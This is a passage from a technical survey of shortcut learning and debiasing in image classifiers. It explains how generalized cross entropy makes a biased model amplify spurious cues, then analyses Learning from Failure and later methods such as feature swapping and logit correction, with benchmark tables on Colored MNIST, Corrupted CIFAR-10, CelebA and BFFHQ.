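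At the start of training, the gradient for the shortcut's inputs is roughly (2λ − 1)n^((c − s)/2) times the gradient for the target's inputs, ignoring constants. Each additional value in the target's product multiplies this ratio by about √n. The factor 2λ − 1 is zero when the shortcut agrees with the label only half the time, so the network learns a simple feature first only if the feature also correlates strongly enough with the label.

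Learning the shortcut then slows down the learning of the target. Qiu and colleagues consider a network whose shortcut part has reached its best possible output under cross entropy, while the rest has learned nothing. The gradient towards the target feature is 4λ(1 − λ) times what it would be without the correlation, or about 4% of that value with 99% agreement (λ = 0.99). The target feature still grows, and in their experiments with unlimited fresh examples, the network eventually learned it perfectly even at 99%.

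LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, follow the whole course of training in a simpler case, where the label depends on whether two inputs differ and a third input is the shortcut. The network has two layers and is trained on small batches with the two-class version of cross entropy. Early on, the shortcut and the target feature grow by similar factors at each step, but the shortcut receives a much larger initial push and soon determines almost every prediction. The bias-aligned examples then have so little loss left that they barely contribute to learning the target, whose growth nearly stops. Even when there are enough examples for the network to learn the target if there were no shortcut, its accuracy approaches 100% on aligned examples and zero on conflicting ones as the number of inputs grows.

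The proof requires the exceptions to become rarer as the number of inputs grows. When LaBonte and Muthukumar simulated training with a larger, fixed share of exceptions, the network later learned the target using a separate group of neurons, but it kept the shortcut.

Other theories also predict that networks learn easy patterns first, but for different reasons. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves that a network learns the spurious feature faster early in training if that feature is frequent and stronger than the target feature. The proof approximates the network's output as linear in its weights. Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, compare learning to compressing the labels into a rule plus a list of corrections. For a small dataset, a simple rule with many corrections gives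 the shorter description. The list grows with the dataset, until a more complex rule with fewer corrections is shorter overall. If this also applies to deliberately biased models, a larger dataset makes it harder to keep the network relying on the shortcut, even when the share of exceptions stays the same.

The order of learning also depends on the training algorithm. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) finds that, in networks without non-linear units, ordinary gradient descent learns the components of the data one after another, starting with the strongest. An idealised version of the newer optimiser Muon learns them all at once, which would leave less of a gap for GCE to widen. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) concludes that computing each step from the whole dataset favours shortcuts, while the randomness of small batches favours the intended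 features. This result concerns which features dominate in the long run, so it is consistent with LaBonte and Muthukumar's proof about which are learned first.

A network sometimes learns the shortcut and the target at the same time. Qiu and colleagues found this with "staircase" functions, in which learning the simple terms helps with the more complex ones. They argue that popular benchmarks hide this possibility because their shortcuts are so much simpler than their targets.

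### The feedback loop

Once a network has begun to learn colour, the loss determines how strongly the exceptions to the colour pattern counteract that learning. An image's pull is the size of the loss's slope with respect to the score of the image's label. If the network gives that label probability p, the pull is 1 − p under cross entropy and p^q(1 − p) under GCE.

In a task with ten classes, every image starts with a target probability of about 0.1. As the network learns colour, the target probability of a bias-conflicting image might drop to 0.01. The image's pull on the network would then rise from 0.90 to 0.99 under cross entropy, but fall from 0.18 to 0.04 under GCE with q = 0.7. Under GCE, as the network relies more on colour, the images that oppose this reliance have less influence on training, which lets the reliance grow further.

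Suppose a network classifies images as zeros or ones, and 99 out of 100 red images show a zero while the other shows a one. If the network uses only colour and gives "zero" a probability of 0.99 for all 100, the images of zeros pull the score for "zero" up and the image of a one pulls it down. Under cross entropy, the zeros have a combined pull of 99 × 0.01 = 0.99 and the image of a one has a pull of 0.99, so they balance exactly. Under GCE with q = 0.7, the zeros still have a combined pull of 0.98, but the pull of the image of a one is only 0.039, about 25 times weaker.

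The table repeats the calculation as the network becomes more confident in the colour rule.

| Probability of "zero" for a red image | Combined pull of the 99 zeros relative to the one: cross entropy | The same under GCE, q = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99 | 99 |
| 0.9 | 11 | 51 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 25 |
| 0.999 | 0.1 | 12 |

With cross entropy, the exception's push against the colour rule balances the majority's push for it when the rule's confidence reaches 0.99, and outweighs it above that. With GCE, the majority's push is still much stronger at 0.999.

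GCE lowers the weight of every image, because the factor p^q is below 1 whenever p is. At q = 0.7, an image with a target probability of 0.99 keeps 99.3% of its weight, while one with a target probability of 0.01 keeps 4%. Nam and colleagues write that GCE up-weights easy images, which is true only relative to the other images.

Wang, Hua and colleagues showed in *Derivative Manipulation for General Example Weighting* (2019) that an image's pull under GCE is greatest when its target probability p is q/(1 + q), which is 0.41 for q = 0.7. The pull grows as p rises to that point, then fades because there is little left to learn from the image. An image at 0.41 has a pull of 0.32, while one the network is almost certain about, at 0.99, has a pull of only 0.01. Early in training, the bias-aligned images gain pull as their target probabilities rise towards 0.41, while the conflicting images lose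 pull as theirs fall. Later, the aligned images still have more combined pull because there are more of them.

### What a colour-only model converges to

We can work out where GCE training would stop for a model that receives only the colour of an image. Such a model must give the same label probabilities for every red image, whatever digit it shows. If s_j is the share of red images with label j, and p_j is the probability the model gives that label, then the average GCE loss on red images is the sum of s_j(1 − p_j^q)/q over all labels.

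The probabilities must add up to one, so the model can raise one only by lowering another. At the minimum, moving a little probability between any two labels brings no gain, which requires s_j p_j^(q−1) to be the same for every label. Solving for p_j gives

p_j proportional to s_j^(1/(1−q)).

As q goes to 0, the exponent goes to 1 and the model reproduces the label shares, as it does with cross entropy. At q = 0.7 the exponent is 3.33, which exaggerates the differences. If 95% of red images are zeros and 5% are ones, the ratio of 19 to 1 becomes 19^3.33, or about 18,000 to 1. Cross entropy gives probabilities of 95% and 5%, while GCE gives about 99.995% and 0.005%. As q approaches 1, all the probability goes to the most common label.

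Sypherd, Diaz and colleagues (2019), in *A Tunable Loss Function for Robust Classification*, prove the general result for α-loss, which is their name for GCE with α = 1/(1 − q), so q = 0.7 corresponds to α = 3.33. They also show that this minimum is unique and that only cross entropy returns the true shares. *A Tunable Loss Function for Binary Classification* (2019) gives the two-class version, in which the best score is α times the logarithm of the ratio of the shares. For a 95/5 split, the gap between the two scores grows from 2.9 with cross entropy to 9.8 with q = 0.7.

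This sharpening alone does not make a better biased model. A colour-only model trained with cross entropy also labels every red image "zero", so it makes the same mistakes. The choice of loss matters because a real biased model sees the whole image and could also learn shape.

### How the full network leaves the shortcut

The colour-only solution is not a minimum of the GCE loss for a network that receives both colour and shape. At a 95/5 split and q = 0.7, this solution has an average GCE loss of 0.071, which the network can reduce to zero by also using shape or by memorising the exceptions one by one. GCE changes how quickly training moves away from the shortcut, but it does not make the shortcut the best solution, because GCE, like cross entropy, is lowest when every training label has probability 1.

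We can estimate how fast the network learns shape by comparing the pulls at the colour-only solution. Aligned and conflicting images pull in opposite directions on colour, so those pulls cancel out. Shape is right for both, so their pulls towards it add up. For cross entropy and a 95/5 split, the average pull towards shape is 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095. Without a shortcut, it would start at 0.5. The ratio of the two, 0.19, is the slowdown of 4λ(1 − λ) that Qiu and colleagues derived. For GCE at q = 0.7, the average pull is about 0.0001, roughly 900 times smaller than for cross entropy.

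These calculations are idealised. A real network starts to learn shape before it has finished learning colour, and it would take a very long time to reach a probability of 99.995%, because the gradients shrink as the probability rises. Optimisers such as Adam partly compensate for small gradients by dividing each step by their recent size, but they do not restore the balance between examples. Most importantly, the factor p^q never reaches zero, so a network that trains for long enough can still memorise the bias-conflicting images.

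The experimental results match the direction of the estimate. On Colored MNIST, Nam and colleagues found that an ordinary network and a GCE-trained one both reached 100% accuracy on bias-aligned images. On bias-conflicting images, the ordinary network was right about half the time, while the GCE-trained network did little better than random guessing. A network that used only colour would score zero on these images, so even the GCE-trained network may have learned a little about shape. In the chest X-ray paper, GCE likewise fitted the bias-aligned images quickly and left a much higher loss on the others.

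Nam and colleagues also measured how much the difference matters to the debiased model. They replaced GCE with cross entropy in the biased model and left the rest of the method unchanged:

| Dataset, 99% bias-aligned | Ordinary training | Biased model trained with cross entropy | Biased model trained with GCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 50.34% | 49.90% | 74.01% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, first version | 22.72% | 25.15% | 41.37% |
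| Corrupted CIFAR-10, second version | 20.71% | 22.90% | 41.29% |

Almost all of the benefit disappeared with cross entropy. This comparison is the strongest evidence that the choice of loss matters and that the natural order of learning is not enough when both networks train to the end.

### Why focal loss would not serve

The reviewer who doubted the "malignant" and "benign" labels also asked Nam and colleagues why they had chosen GCE. Many losses, including the well-known focal loss, treat confident and unconfident examples differently. Focal loss multiplies cross entropy by (1 − p)^γ, where γ is a positive number that sets the strength of the effect. This factor is small for images that the network already classifies well, so focal loss concentrates training on the hard ones, while a biased model needs training that concentrates on the easy ones.

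Because the factor itself depends on p, the pull has two terms. For γ = 2 it is (1 − p)³ − 2p(1 − p)² log p, which is 0.000003 for an image with p = 0.99 and 1.06 for an image with p = 0.01. In the example with 100 red images, the single exception therefore pulls about 3,600 times harder than the 99 other images together.

Focal loss also flattens the probabilities that GCE sharpens. *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation* (Charoenphakdee, Vongkulbhisal and colleagues, 2020) proves that a model with the lowest possible focal loss still ranks the most common label first. But whenever the model's highest probability lies between 0.5 and 1, that probability is too low, except in special cases such as an exact tie. For a 95/5 split of labels and γ = 2, solving the paper's equations gives predicted probabilities of about 75% and 25%.

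| Loss | Colour-only output for a 95/5 split | 99 images at 0.99 against one at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| GCE, q = 0.7 | 99.995% / 0.005% | The 99 pull 25 times harder |
| Cross entropy | 95% / 5% | Equal |
| Focal loss, γ = 2 | 75% / 25% | The one pulls 3,600 times harder |

*Discover and Mitigate Unknown Biases with Debiasing Alternate Networks* (2022) tried training the final classifier directly with focal loss, which stresses the exceptions, instead of using a biased model. On Multi-Color MNIST, a dataset of coloured digits, this did worse than ordinary training. A likely reason is that the weights come from the network being trained, so an exception loses its extra weight once the network has fitted it, however it did so.

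Focal weighting works better when the weights come from a separate biased model. *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (2019) introduced this for language tasks. It multiplies the main model's loss by (1 − p)^γ, where p comes from a model that sees only the biased part of the input. With γ = 1, this is the reweighting baseline of Clark and colleagues. Vandenhirtz and colleagues used GCE for the biased classifier and a focal-style weight for the debiased one. With 1% bias-conflicting images, their method reached 80.03% on Colored MNIST. Replacing the focal-style weight with Nam and colleagues' weighting formula lowered this to 74.22%.

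## Learning from Failure: two networks trained side by side

Nam and colleagues brought GCE into debiasing in 2020 with Learning from Failure (LfF), the source of the weighting formula that Vandenhirtz and colleagues compared with their own. LfF trains a biased model and a debiased model at the same time. It trains the biased model with GCE and uses that model's loss on each image to help determine the image's weight in the debiased model's training.

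### The training step

Both networks use the same batch of labelled images at each step:

1. The biased model takes a step that lowers its GCE loss, summed over the batch.
2. Each image gets a weight, W, computed from the two networks' losses on it.
3. The debiased model takes a step that lowers its cross entropy, with each image's loss multiplied by W.

The biased model trains exactly as it would on its own, because it receives nothing from the debiased model. The two can therefore train side by side, or the biased model can train first, and Mucsányi and colleagues list both arrangements. Training two networks roughly doubles the computation, but users keep only the debiased one, which runs as fast as an ordinary network.

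Nam and colleagues call W the relative difficulty score:

W = CE_B / (CE_B + CE_D)

Here CE_B is the biased model's cross entropy on the image, even though that model trains with GCE, and CE_D is the debiased model's. W lies between 0 and 1 and is close to 1 when the biased model does much worse on an image than the debiased model. The table gives W for the coloured digits, where most zeros are red.

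| Image | Target probability, biased model | Target probability, debiased model | CE_B | CE_D | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any image, before training | 0.10 | 0.10 | 2.30 | 2.30 | 0.50 |
| Red zero (bias-aligned) | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.02 |
| Green zero (bias-conflicting) | 0.01 | 0.60 | 4.61 | 0.51 | 0.90 |
| Green zero, later in training | 0.01 | 0.99 | 4.61 | 0.01 | 1.00 |

At first every image has the same weight. Once the biased model has learned colour, a green zero counts about 47 times as much as a red one. If there are 99 red zeros for each green one, the red zeros have a combined weight of 1.9 and the green one has a weight of 0.9, so the majority's advantage shrinks from 99:1 to about 2:1.

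In the last row, the weight of the green zero goes up even though the debiased model has learned it. Mucsányi and colleagues point out that this does little harm, because W multiplies a loss that has become very small. The weighted loss is CE_B × CE_D / (CE_B + CE_D), which is always smaller than either CE_B or CE_D. A red zero with a CE_B of 0.01 therefore adds less than 0.01 to the debiased model's loss, however badly that model does on it.

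### Settings

The loss on a single image can jump from one epoch to the next, so Nam and colleagues compute W from a running average of each image's losses, with a decay of 0.7. In the usual form of this average, the new value is 70% of the old value plus 30% of the latest loss. Each image comes up once per epoch, so the average mostly reflects the last few epochs.

"Learning from Failure" takes q = 0.7 from Zhang and Sabuncu without tuning it for biased data. Its other settings have values that suit an ordinary network. The weighting formula deliberately has no hyperparameters, because tuning them would require knowledge of the bias.

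| Dataset | Network | Learning rate | Epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | three hidden layers of 100 units | 0.001 | 100 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | ResNet-20 | 0.001 | 200 |
| CelebA | ResNet-18, pretrained | 0.0001 | 50 |
| BAR | ResNet-18, pretrained | 0.0001 | 90 |

ResNet-18 and ResNet-20 are standard image networks with 18 and 20 layers. All the results of Nam and colleagues are averages over three runs.

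### Results on digits and damaged photographs

The table shows the accuracies Nam and colleagues reported in 2020 on unbiased test sets for their first version of Corrupted CIFAR-10. "Ordinary" means a single network trained with cross entropy.

| Bias-aligned share | Colored MNIST: ordinary | Group DRO | LfF | Corrupted CIFAR-10: ordinary | Group DRO | LfF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77.63% | 84.50% | 85.39% | 45.24% | 53.15% | 59.95% |
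| 98% | 62.29% | 76.30% | 80.48% | 30.21% | 40.19% | 49.43% |
| 99% | 50.34% | 71.33% | 74.01% | 22.72% | 32.11% | 41.37% |
| 99.5% | 35.34% | 59.67% | 63.39% | 17.93% | 29.26% | 31.66% |

On Colored MNIST, LfF's accuracy gain over ordinary training grows from 8 points to 28 as bias-conflicting images become rarer. On Corrupted CIFAR-10, the gain is largest, at about 19 points, for intermediate proportions of these images, and falls to 14 when they make up only 0.5% of the data. When 99% of the images are bias-aligned, LfF recovers about half of the accuracy an ordinary network loses because of the correlation on Colored MNIST, and a third on Corrupted CIFAR-10.

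LfF beat group DRO in all but one comparison, although group DRO uses a bias label for each image. The exception was the second version of Corrupted CIFAR-10 with 99.5% bias-aligned images, where group DRO reached 34.25% accuracy and LfF 34.11%, a difference well within the variation between runs.

Bias labels are useful, but group DRO has trouble using them when exceptions are rare. It treats each combination of digit and colour as a group, so when 99.5% of images are bias-aligned, the 300 exceptions are spread over 90 groups of about three images each. A network can easily memorise three images, which lowers the group's training loss without teaching the network much about shape. Using the labels to draw each batch equally from every group is simpler and works better. In *Gradient Extrapolation for Debiased Representation Learning* (2025), a network trained this way with 1% exceptions reached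 84.36% on Colored MNIST and 50.08% on Corrupted CIFAR-10, compared with 68.78% and 38.30% for group DRO and 61.89% and 33.07% for LfF.

Nam and colleagues also varied how easy the bias was to detect, keeping 99% of the images bias-aligned. Making the digit colours more or less uniform hardly mattered, and LfF's accuracy stayed between 72% and 76%. As the damage to the photographs became more severe, accuracy fell from 35.37% to 22.72% with ordinary training and from 52.12% to 41.37% with LfF. The researchers take this as support for the idea that biases do more harm when they are easier to detect. But severe damage also makes the objects harder to recognise, so the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

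### Results on faces and actions

The CelebA experiments use real photographs in which gender goes with the target attribute, so pictures of blond men, for example, are bias-conflicting.

| Target attribute | Test images | Ordinary | Group DRO | LfF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hair colour | all four groups | 70.25% | 85.43% | 84.24% |
| Hair colour | bias-conflicting only | 52.52% | 83.40% | 81.24% |
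| Heavy make-up | all four groups | 62.00% | 64.88% | 66.20% |
| Heavy make-up | bias-conflicting only | 33.75% | 50.24% | 45.48% |

LfF came close to group DRO on hair colour without using any gender labels, but it helped much less with make-up. Its 45.48% accuracy on the bias-conflicting make-up images is worse than guessing between the two possible answers, so the network must still have relied heavily on gender. Nam and colleagues note that LfF has the higher average here because group DRO optimizes for the worst group rather than the average.

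On BAR, the dataset of actions in their usual places, LfF reached an average accuracy of 62.98%, compared with 59.74% for ReBias and 51.85% for ordinary training. Group DRO could not be used because BAR has no bias labels. The evaluation set is small, and results for individual actions varied a lot. Accuracy on climbing was 79.36% with LfF and 59.05% with ordinary training, which had a standard deviation of 17 points over the three runs. On throwing, LfF reached 33.72% and ordinary training 28.62%.

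LfF's gain on BAR was much smaller in a later evaluation. In *Improving Evaluation of Debiasing in Image Classification*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2022) trained seven methods five times each on a version of BAR in which 1% of the training photographs were exceptions. On test photographs of actions outside their usual places, ordinary training reached 64.79% and LfF 65.36%. The data differ from those used in 2020, but the ordinary network did better than LfF had then, which suggests that part of the original gain came from a weak baseline.

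### The 2020 figures in later comparisons

Other groups have confirmed that LfF helps on Colored MNIST when exceptions are rare, but they disagree about how much. With 1% exceptions, Lee and colleagues measured 76.17% for LfF and 49.87% for ordinary training, a gain of 26 points that is close to the original 24. *Gradient Extrapolation for Debiased Representation Learning* reports a gain of only 10 points, from 52.09% to 61.89%, using figures from an earlier paper. Vandenhirtz and colleagues also found a gain of about 10 points. Some of the disagreement probably comes from differences between versions of Colored MNIST, and some may come from how each group chose its settings.

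LfF is no longer among the most accurate methods that work without bias labels. *Gradient Extrapolation for Debiased Representation Learning* reports that its method reached 83.98% accuracy on Colored MNIST and 45.60% on Corrupted CIFAR-10 at 1% exceptions, about 22 and 13 points above its figures for LfF. In their paper on amplifying bias, Lee and colleagues improved LfF by filtering likely exceptions out of the biased model's training data.

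Later papers still use LfF as a baseline or reuse parts of it. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2026) compares its results with LfF's. *Diffusing DeBias* (2025) keeps the relative difficulty score but replaces the GCE-trained network with another biased model, trained beforehand and then frozen.

### What each part contributes

Nam and colleagues plotted the accuracy of the debiased model, the biased model and an ordinary network during training. On Colored MNIST, the biased model and the ordinary network were perfect on bias-aligned images but much worse on bias-conflicting ones. The debiased model reached about 80% on both, so it had learned a rule that worked about equally well whatever the colour.

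The method depends on the biased model failing on the exceptions. Almost all of the benefit disappears when the biased model trains with cross entropy instead of generalized cross entropy. On the bias-conflicting images of Colored MNIST alone, the debiased model's accuracy falls from 74.19% to 44.44%, compared with 44.83% for ordinary training.

If the biased model is trained with cross entropy, it is a second ordinary network. Both networks then learn the same things at about the same speed, so their losses on any given image are similar and the formula for W gives a value close to 0.5. This holds for both bias-aligned and bias-conflicting images, so every image has about the same weight, as in ordinary training.

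When a reviewer asked how the weighting formula compares with earlier ways of using a biased model, Nam and colleagues kept their GCE-trained biased model but replaced the formula with the rule that Cadene, Dancette and colleagues introduced in *RUBi* (2019) for answering questions about pictures. RUBi's biased part receives only the question. Its output becomes a mask with a number between 0 and 1 for each possible answer, and RUBi multiplies the main model's scores by these numbers before computing the loss.

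In an example from Cadene and colleagues, the question is "What color is the banana?" and the mask favours "yellow". If the picture shows a yellow banana, the mask raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.80 to 0.94 and lowers the loss from 0.22 to 0.06, so the main model has less to learn from that picture. If the banana is green, the mask raises the loss from 0.69 to 1.20. The mask is used only during training.

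With this rule, accuracy on Colored MNIST was 52.41%, compared with 74.01% for the original formula. It improved on ordinary training by 0.6 to 2.6 points at the four shares of bias-aligned images. Nam and colleagues concluded that reweighting examples is generally more effective than changing a network's predictions.

That is a broad conclusion to draw from one rule on one dataset. Mucsányi and colleagues reproduce results from the ReBias experiments, which used coloured backgrounds and a biased model with access to only one pixel at a time. With 99.5% of the images bias-aligned, RUBi reached 90.4%, compared with 76.0% for ReBias and 72.1% for ordinary training. RUBi's mask can evidently work well with a different biased model, so the poor result with LfF may come from combining the mask with LfF.

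### Lower accuracy on bias-aligned images

One reviewer of the paper by Nam and colleagues noticed that the debiased model was only about 60% accurate on bias-aligned images in Corrupted CIFAR-10. The reviewer asked whether improving accuracy on the other images requires losing accuracy on these.

We can calculate the loss in accuracy from the published averages. A tenth of the images in the unbiased test sets for Colored MNIST and Corrupted CIFAR-10 are bias-aligned, as are two of the four groups in CelebA. This lets us work out the accuracy on the bias-aligned part from the accuracy on the whole test set and on the bias-conflicting part. The table gives the results for 99% bias-aligned training data and for CelebA.

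| Dataset | Ordinary, aligned | LfF, aligned | Ordinary, conflicting | LfF, conflicting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 99.9% | 72% | 44.8% | 74.2% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, first version | 99.0% | 58% | 14.2% | 39.6% |
| CelebA, hair colour | 88.0% | 87.2% | 52.5% | 81.2% |
| CelebA, heavy make-up | 90.3% | 86.9% | 33.8% | 45.5% |

For hair colour, LfF gains 29 points on the exceptions and loses less than one on the other images. On the two artificial datasets, it loses as much as it gains, or more. If 99% of the images the network saw after training were bias-aligned, as in training, LfF would lower accuracy from about 99% to 72% on the digits and from 98% to 58% on the photographs. LfF is the better choice only if fewer than about 52% of those digits, or 38% of those photographs, are bias-aligned.

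Nam and colleagues replied that this is not a true trade-off. They argued that debiasing stops the network from using a misleading pattern without making it worse at learning the intended one. As evidence, they pointed to the network's similar accuracy on both kinds of image.

The reply is partly right for Colored MNIST. The debiased model's accuracies of 72% and 74% are similar, and it has learned more about shape than the ordinary network. But a network trained on digits whose colours carried no information reached 96.41% with shape alone. Giving up colour would therefore lower accuracy by only 3 or 4 points, and the other 24 points are lost because LfF learns shape less well than the network can. On Corrupted CIFAR-10 the accuracies are not similar, so the debiased model still relies partly on the type of damage.

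The weights may explain this. Nearly all the zeros in the training set are red, and they contain plenty of information about the shape of a zero, but LfF gives them very little weight. The score also falls as the debiased model does worse on them, which works against correcting its mistakes. If the biased model gives a red zero a target probability of 0.99 and the debiased model gives it 0.60, the image's pull on the debiased model is W × (1 − 0.60), or 0.008. If the debiased model instead gives it 0.01, W drops to 0.002, and so does the pull. In ordinary training, the same change would raise the pull from 0.40 to 0.99.

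If this explanation is correct, LfF should do worst relative to ordinary training when the data contain enough exceptions for an ordinary network to learn the target attribute without help. Lee and colleagues' results fit this prediction. The next table gives them for training sets with 1% and 20% bias-conflicting images. Waterbirds is a set of bird photographs in which the target attribute is the type of bird (waterbird or landbird) and the bias attribute is the background (water or land).

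| Dataset | Exceptions in training | Ordinary, unbiased test set | LfF, unbiased test set | Ordinary, conflicting only | LfF, conflicting only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 1% | 49.87% | 76.17% | 44.11% | 74.88% |
| Colored MNIST | 20% | 92.77% | 90.76% | 92.01% | 89.95% |
| BFFHQ | 1% | 78.05% | 73.37% | 57.26% | 60.72% |
| BFFHQ | 20% | 95.47% | 83.59% | 92.92% | 81.36% |
| Waterbirds | 1% | 64.28% | 61.69% | 37.91% | 62.19% |
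| Waterbirds | 20% | 79.23% | 72.94% | 69.47% | 72.04% |

When 20% of the training images were exceptions, LfF was less accurate than ordinary training on all three unbiased test sets. On BFFHQ, it also scored 12 points lower on the bias-conflicting images alone. LfF must have learned the target attribute less well, because the shortcut gives the wrong answer on those images and giving it up would not lower accuracy there.

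Having few exceptions doesn't guarantee an overall gain either, as the results with 1% exceptions show. On Waterbirds, LfF raised accuracy on the bias-conflicting images by 24 points but lost even more on the bias-aligned images, so its accuracy on the whole test set fell by almost 3 points. Bias-conflicting and overall accuracy both improved only on Colored MNIST.

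## Other ways to use the biased model's output

LfF uses only the biased model's loss on each image, to set how much that image counts in training. This weighting adds no new examples of the target attribute. If only a few hundred images go against the bias, a network can memorise them whatever their weights.

Lee and colleagues (2021) measured how much this matters by varying the number of different bias-conflicting images available for training and, separately, the share of each batch that these images made up. The table gives accuracy on unbiased test sets.

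| Bias-conflicting images available | Share of each batch | Colored MNIST | Corrupted CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| those of the 1% dataset | 1% | 49.91% | 23.98% |
| those of the 1% dataset | 50% | 67.19% | 33.08% |
| those of the 5% dataset | 1% | 77.97% | 36.66% |
| those of the 5% dataset | 50% | 83.77% | 46.99% |

More varied bias-conflicting images helped more than repetition of the same ones on both Colored MNIST and Corrupted CIFAR-10. On Colored MNIST, showing the 491 bias-conflicting images in the 1% version far more often raised accuracy by 17 points, while drawing from the 2,449 in the 5% version without showing them more often raised it by 28. Some later methods therefore use the biased model to create new bias-conflicting examples. Others keep the existing images and try to improve on loss-based weighting.

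### Features

An encoder is the part of a network that turns an image into a list of numbers, called features, from which a classifier computes the scores. Lee and colleagues train two encoders side by side, one meant to capture the bias attribute and the other the target attribute. Each encoder has its own classifier, which receives both lists of features, but the classifier's loss updates only the encoder it belongs to.

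The bias side trains with GCE, though the paper does not state q. The target side trains with cross entropy multiplied by LfF's relative difficulty score. After 10,000 steps, once the two kinds of feature have begun to separate, the method starts shuffling the bias features among the images in each batch. For example, the shape features of a red 0 might be paired with the colour features of a green 1. The target classifier must then predict 0 and the bias classifier 1.

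The combination resembles a green zero, even though both source images are bias-aligned. Swapping therefore uses the many red zeros to which LfF gives almost no weight, including their variation in shape. It needs no image generator because it swaps features rather than pixels.

When 1% of the training examples were exceptions, feature swapping reached 81.73% accuracy on Colored MNIST, compared with 61.89% for LfF and 52.09% for ordinary training. The gain over LfF was much smaller on Corrupted CIFAR-10, where feature swapping reached 36.49% and LfF reached 33.07%. On the bias-conflicting faces of BFFHQ, with 0.5% exceptions in training, feature swapping reached 63.87%, LfF 62.20% and ordinary training 56.87%.

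On Colored MNIST, the two encoders reached 74.03% without any swapping, which accounts for 12 of the 20 points gained over LfF. Swapping from the first step lowered accuracy to 72.29%, probably because shuffling features that still mix colour and shape produces misleading examples. Lee and colleagues did not test the method with a different loss on the bias side, so their experiments do not show how much its accuracy depends on GCE.

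The method also depends on how well the features separate. The bias classifier's predictions matched the colour of 98.07% of test images on Colored MNIST, but on BFFHQ they matched the person's gender only 49.00% of the time, which is no better than guessing. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that complete separation is still difficult for attributes as complex as age and gender.

Vandenhirtz and colleagues also use two encoders, with GCE on the bias side, but add a decoder that reconstructs the image from both sets of features. The encoders and decoder form a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and rebuild images. To show users what the bias is, the method changes the bias features by roughly the smallest amount that changes the biased classifier's answer, then decodes the result. Any differences between this image and the original reconstruction point to the bias.

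On Colored MNIST, this often changed the colour but not the digit, though sometimes it made no visible difference. Swapping the bias features, as Lee and colleagues do, tended to change the digit as well. On Corrupted CIFAR-10, neither method separated the features well enough to produce useful images.

The focal-style weight of Vandenhirtz and colleagues depends only on the biased classifier, so it doesn't change when the debiased model does worse on a red zero. LfF's relative difficulty score falls in that case. The focal-style weight also needs no stabilising, whereas LfF averages the losses over time and rescales them within each class.

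This difference may partly explain why the focal-style weight did better in the direct comparison. With 1% exceptions, it raised accuracy from 31.64% to 35.17% on Corrupted CIFAR-10, in addition to the gain of about six points on Colored MNIST. But plain LfF, without a decoder, reached 39.39% on Corrupted CIFAR-10 in the same experiments. Vandenhirtz and colleagues attribute this to a trade-off between accuracy and the ability to display the bias. Feature swapping reached only 31.22%, so another group's experiments did not reproduce its lead over LfF on this dataset.

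### Probabilities

A biased model that classifies by colour can also detect colour. If it predicts "zero", the digit is probably red. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) use this in *Avoiding Spurious Correlations via Logit Correction* to estimate how common each combination of digit and colour is, and then correct the debiased model's logits (its scores before softmax) during training. They train the biased model using GCE with q = 0.7, except on Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs, where they use q = 0.8.

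The correction adds the logarithm of a combination's share of the training data to the score of the corresponding class. Suppose 99% of the digits are bias-aligned and all ten digits are equally common. Red zeros then make up 9.9% of the data and red ones about 0.011%. For a red image, the correction favours "zero" over "one" by log(9.9/0.011), or about 6.8.

If the network gives all ten digits the same score, the corrected probabilities for a red image are 99% for "zero" and 0.11% for each other digit, which are exactly the shares of those labels among red images. The correction already includes everything colour reveals about the label, so the network cannot lower its average loss further by learning colour and has to use shape. After training, users leave out the correction, so the predictions depend only on the network's own scores.

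Liu and colleagues prove that the ideal solution to this training problem maximises group-balanced accuracy, the average accuracy over all combinations of label and bias attribute. They assume that each image has exactly one value of the bias attribute and that the estimated shares are correct.

Since the data have no colour labels, the method estimates the shares from the biased model. It treats the model's most probable class as the colour and keeps a moving average of the model's probabilities over recent batches. Updating the estimates only once per epoch gave significantly worse results. GCE's sharpening effect helps here. With a 95/5 split, the colour-only model gives "zero" a probability of 99.995% for a red digit. This is about right as the chance that the digit is red, though far too high as the chance that it is a zero.

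Reading colours from class predictions assumes that each digit has its own usual colour. Liu and colleagues also tested data in which zeros and ones shared a colour. With 1% exceptions, accounting for the shared colour gave 78.57% and ignoring it gave 78.05%, so this kind of violation does little harm.

They argue that correcting scores has an advantage over weighting examples. An example's margin is the score of its label minus the highest score of any other class. They cite theoretical work showing that a linear classifier with enough parameters to fit all the data eventually reaches the same largest-margin solution with or without weights, so weights affect only how training gets there. The score correction changes the solution because it requires a larger margin for rare combinations.

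To test this, they trained only the last layer of a pretrained network on Corrupted CIFAR-10 with 5% exceptions. Ordinary training reached 20.77% accuracy, weighting 23.75% and score correction 30.20%. They also trained a whole network, using true group labels for both weighting and score correction. Ordinary training reached 39.51%, weighting 42.13% and score correction 54.31%. The second comparison is especially informative because errors in the biased model cannot affect it.

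The full method also creates new examples by blending images, which Liu and colleagues call Group MixUp. It takes an image that the biased model gets wrong and mixes in up to half of another image with the same label that the biased model gets right. On the bias-conflicting faces of BFFHQ, with 0.5% exceptions in training, the parts contributed as follows:

| Method | Accuracy on bias-conflicting faces |
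|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 56.87% |
| Blending only | 63.22% |
| Score correction only | 66.51% |
| Both | 69.67% |

LfF reached 62.2% in their experiments. On Colored MNIST with 1% exceptions, the full method scored 82.25%, slightly above the 81.73% that Lee and colleagues had reported for feature swapping. Its lead was larger with 0.5% exceptions, at 71.25% against 65.22%. On CelebA hair colour, its accuracy for the worst-performing group was 88.1%, close to group DRO's 88.9%.

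### Gradients

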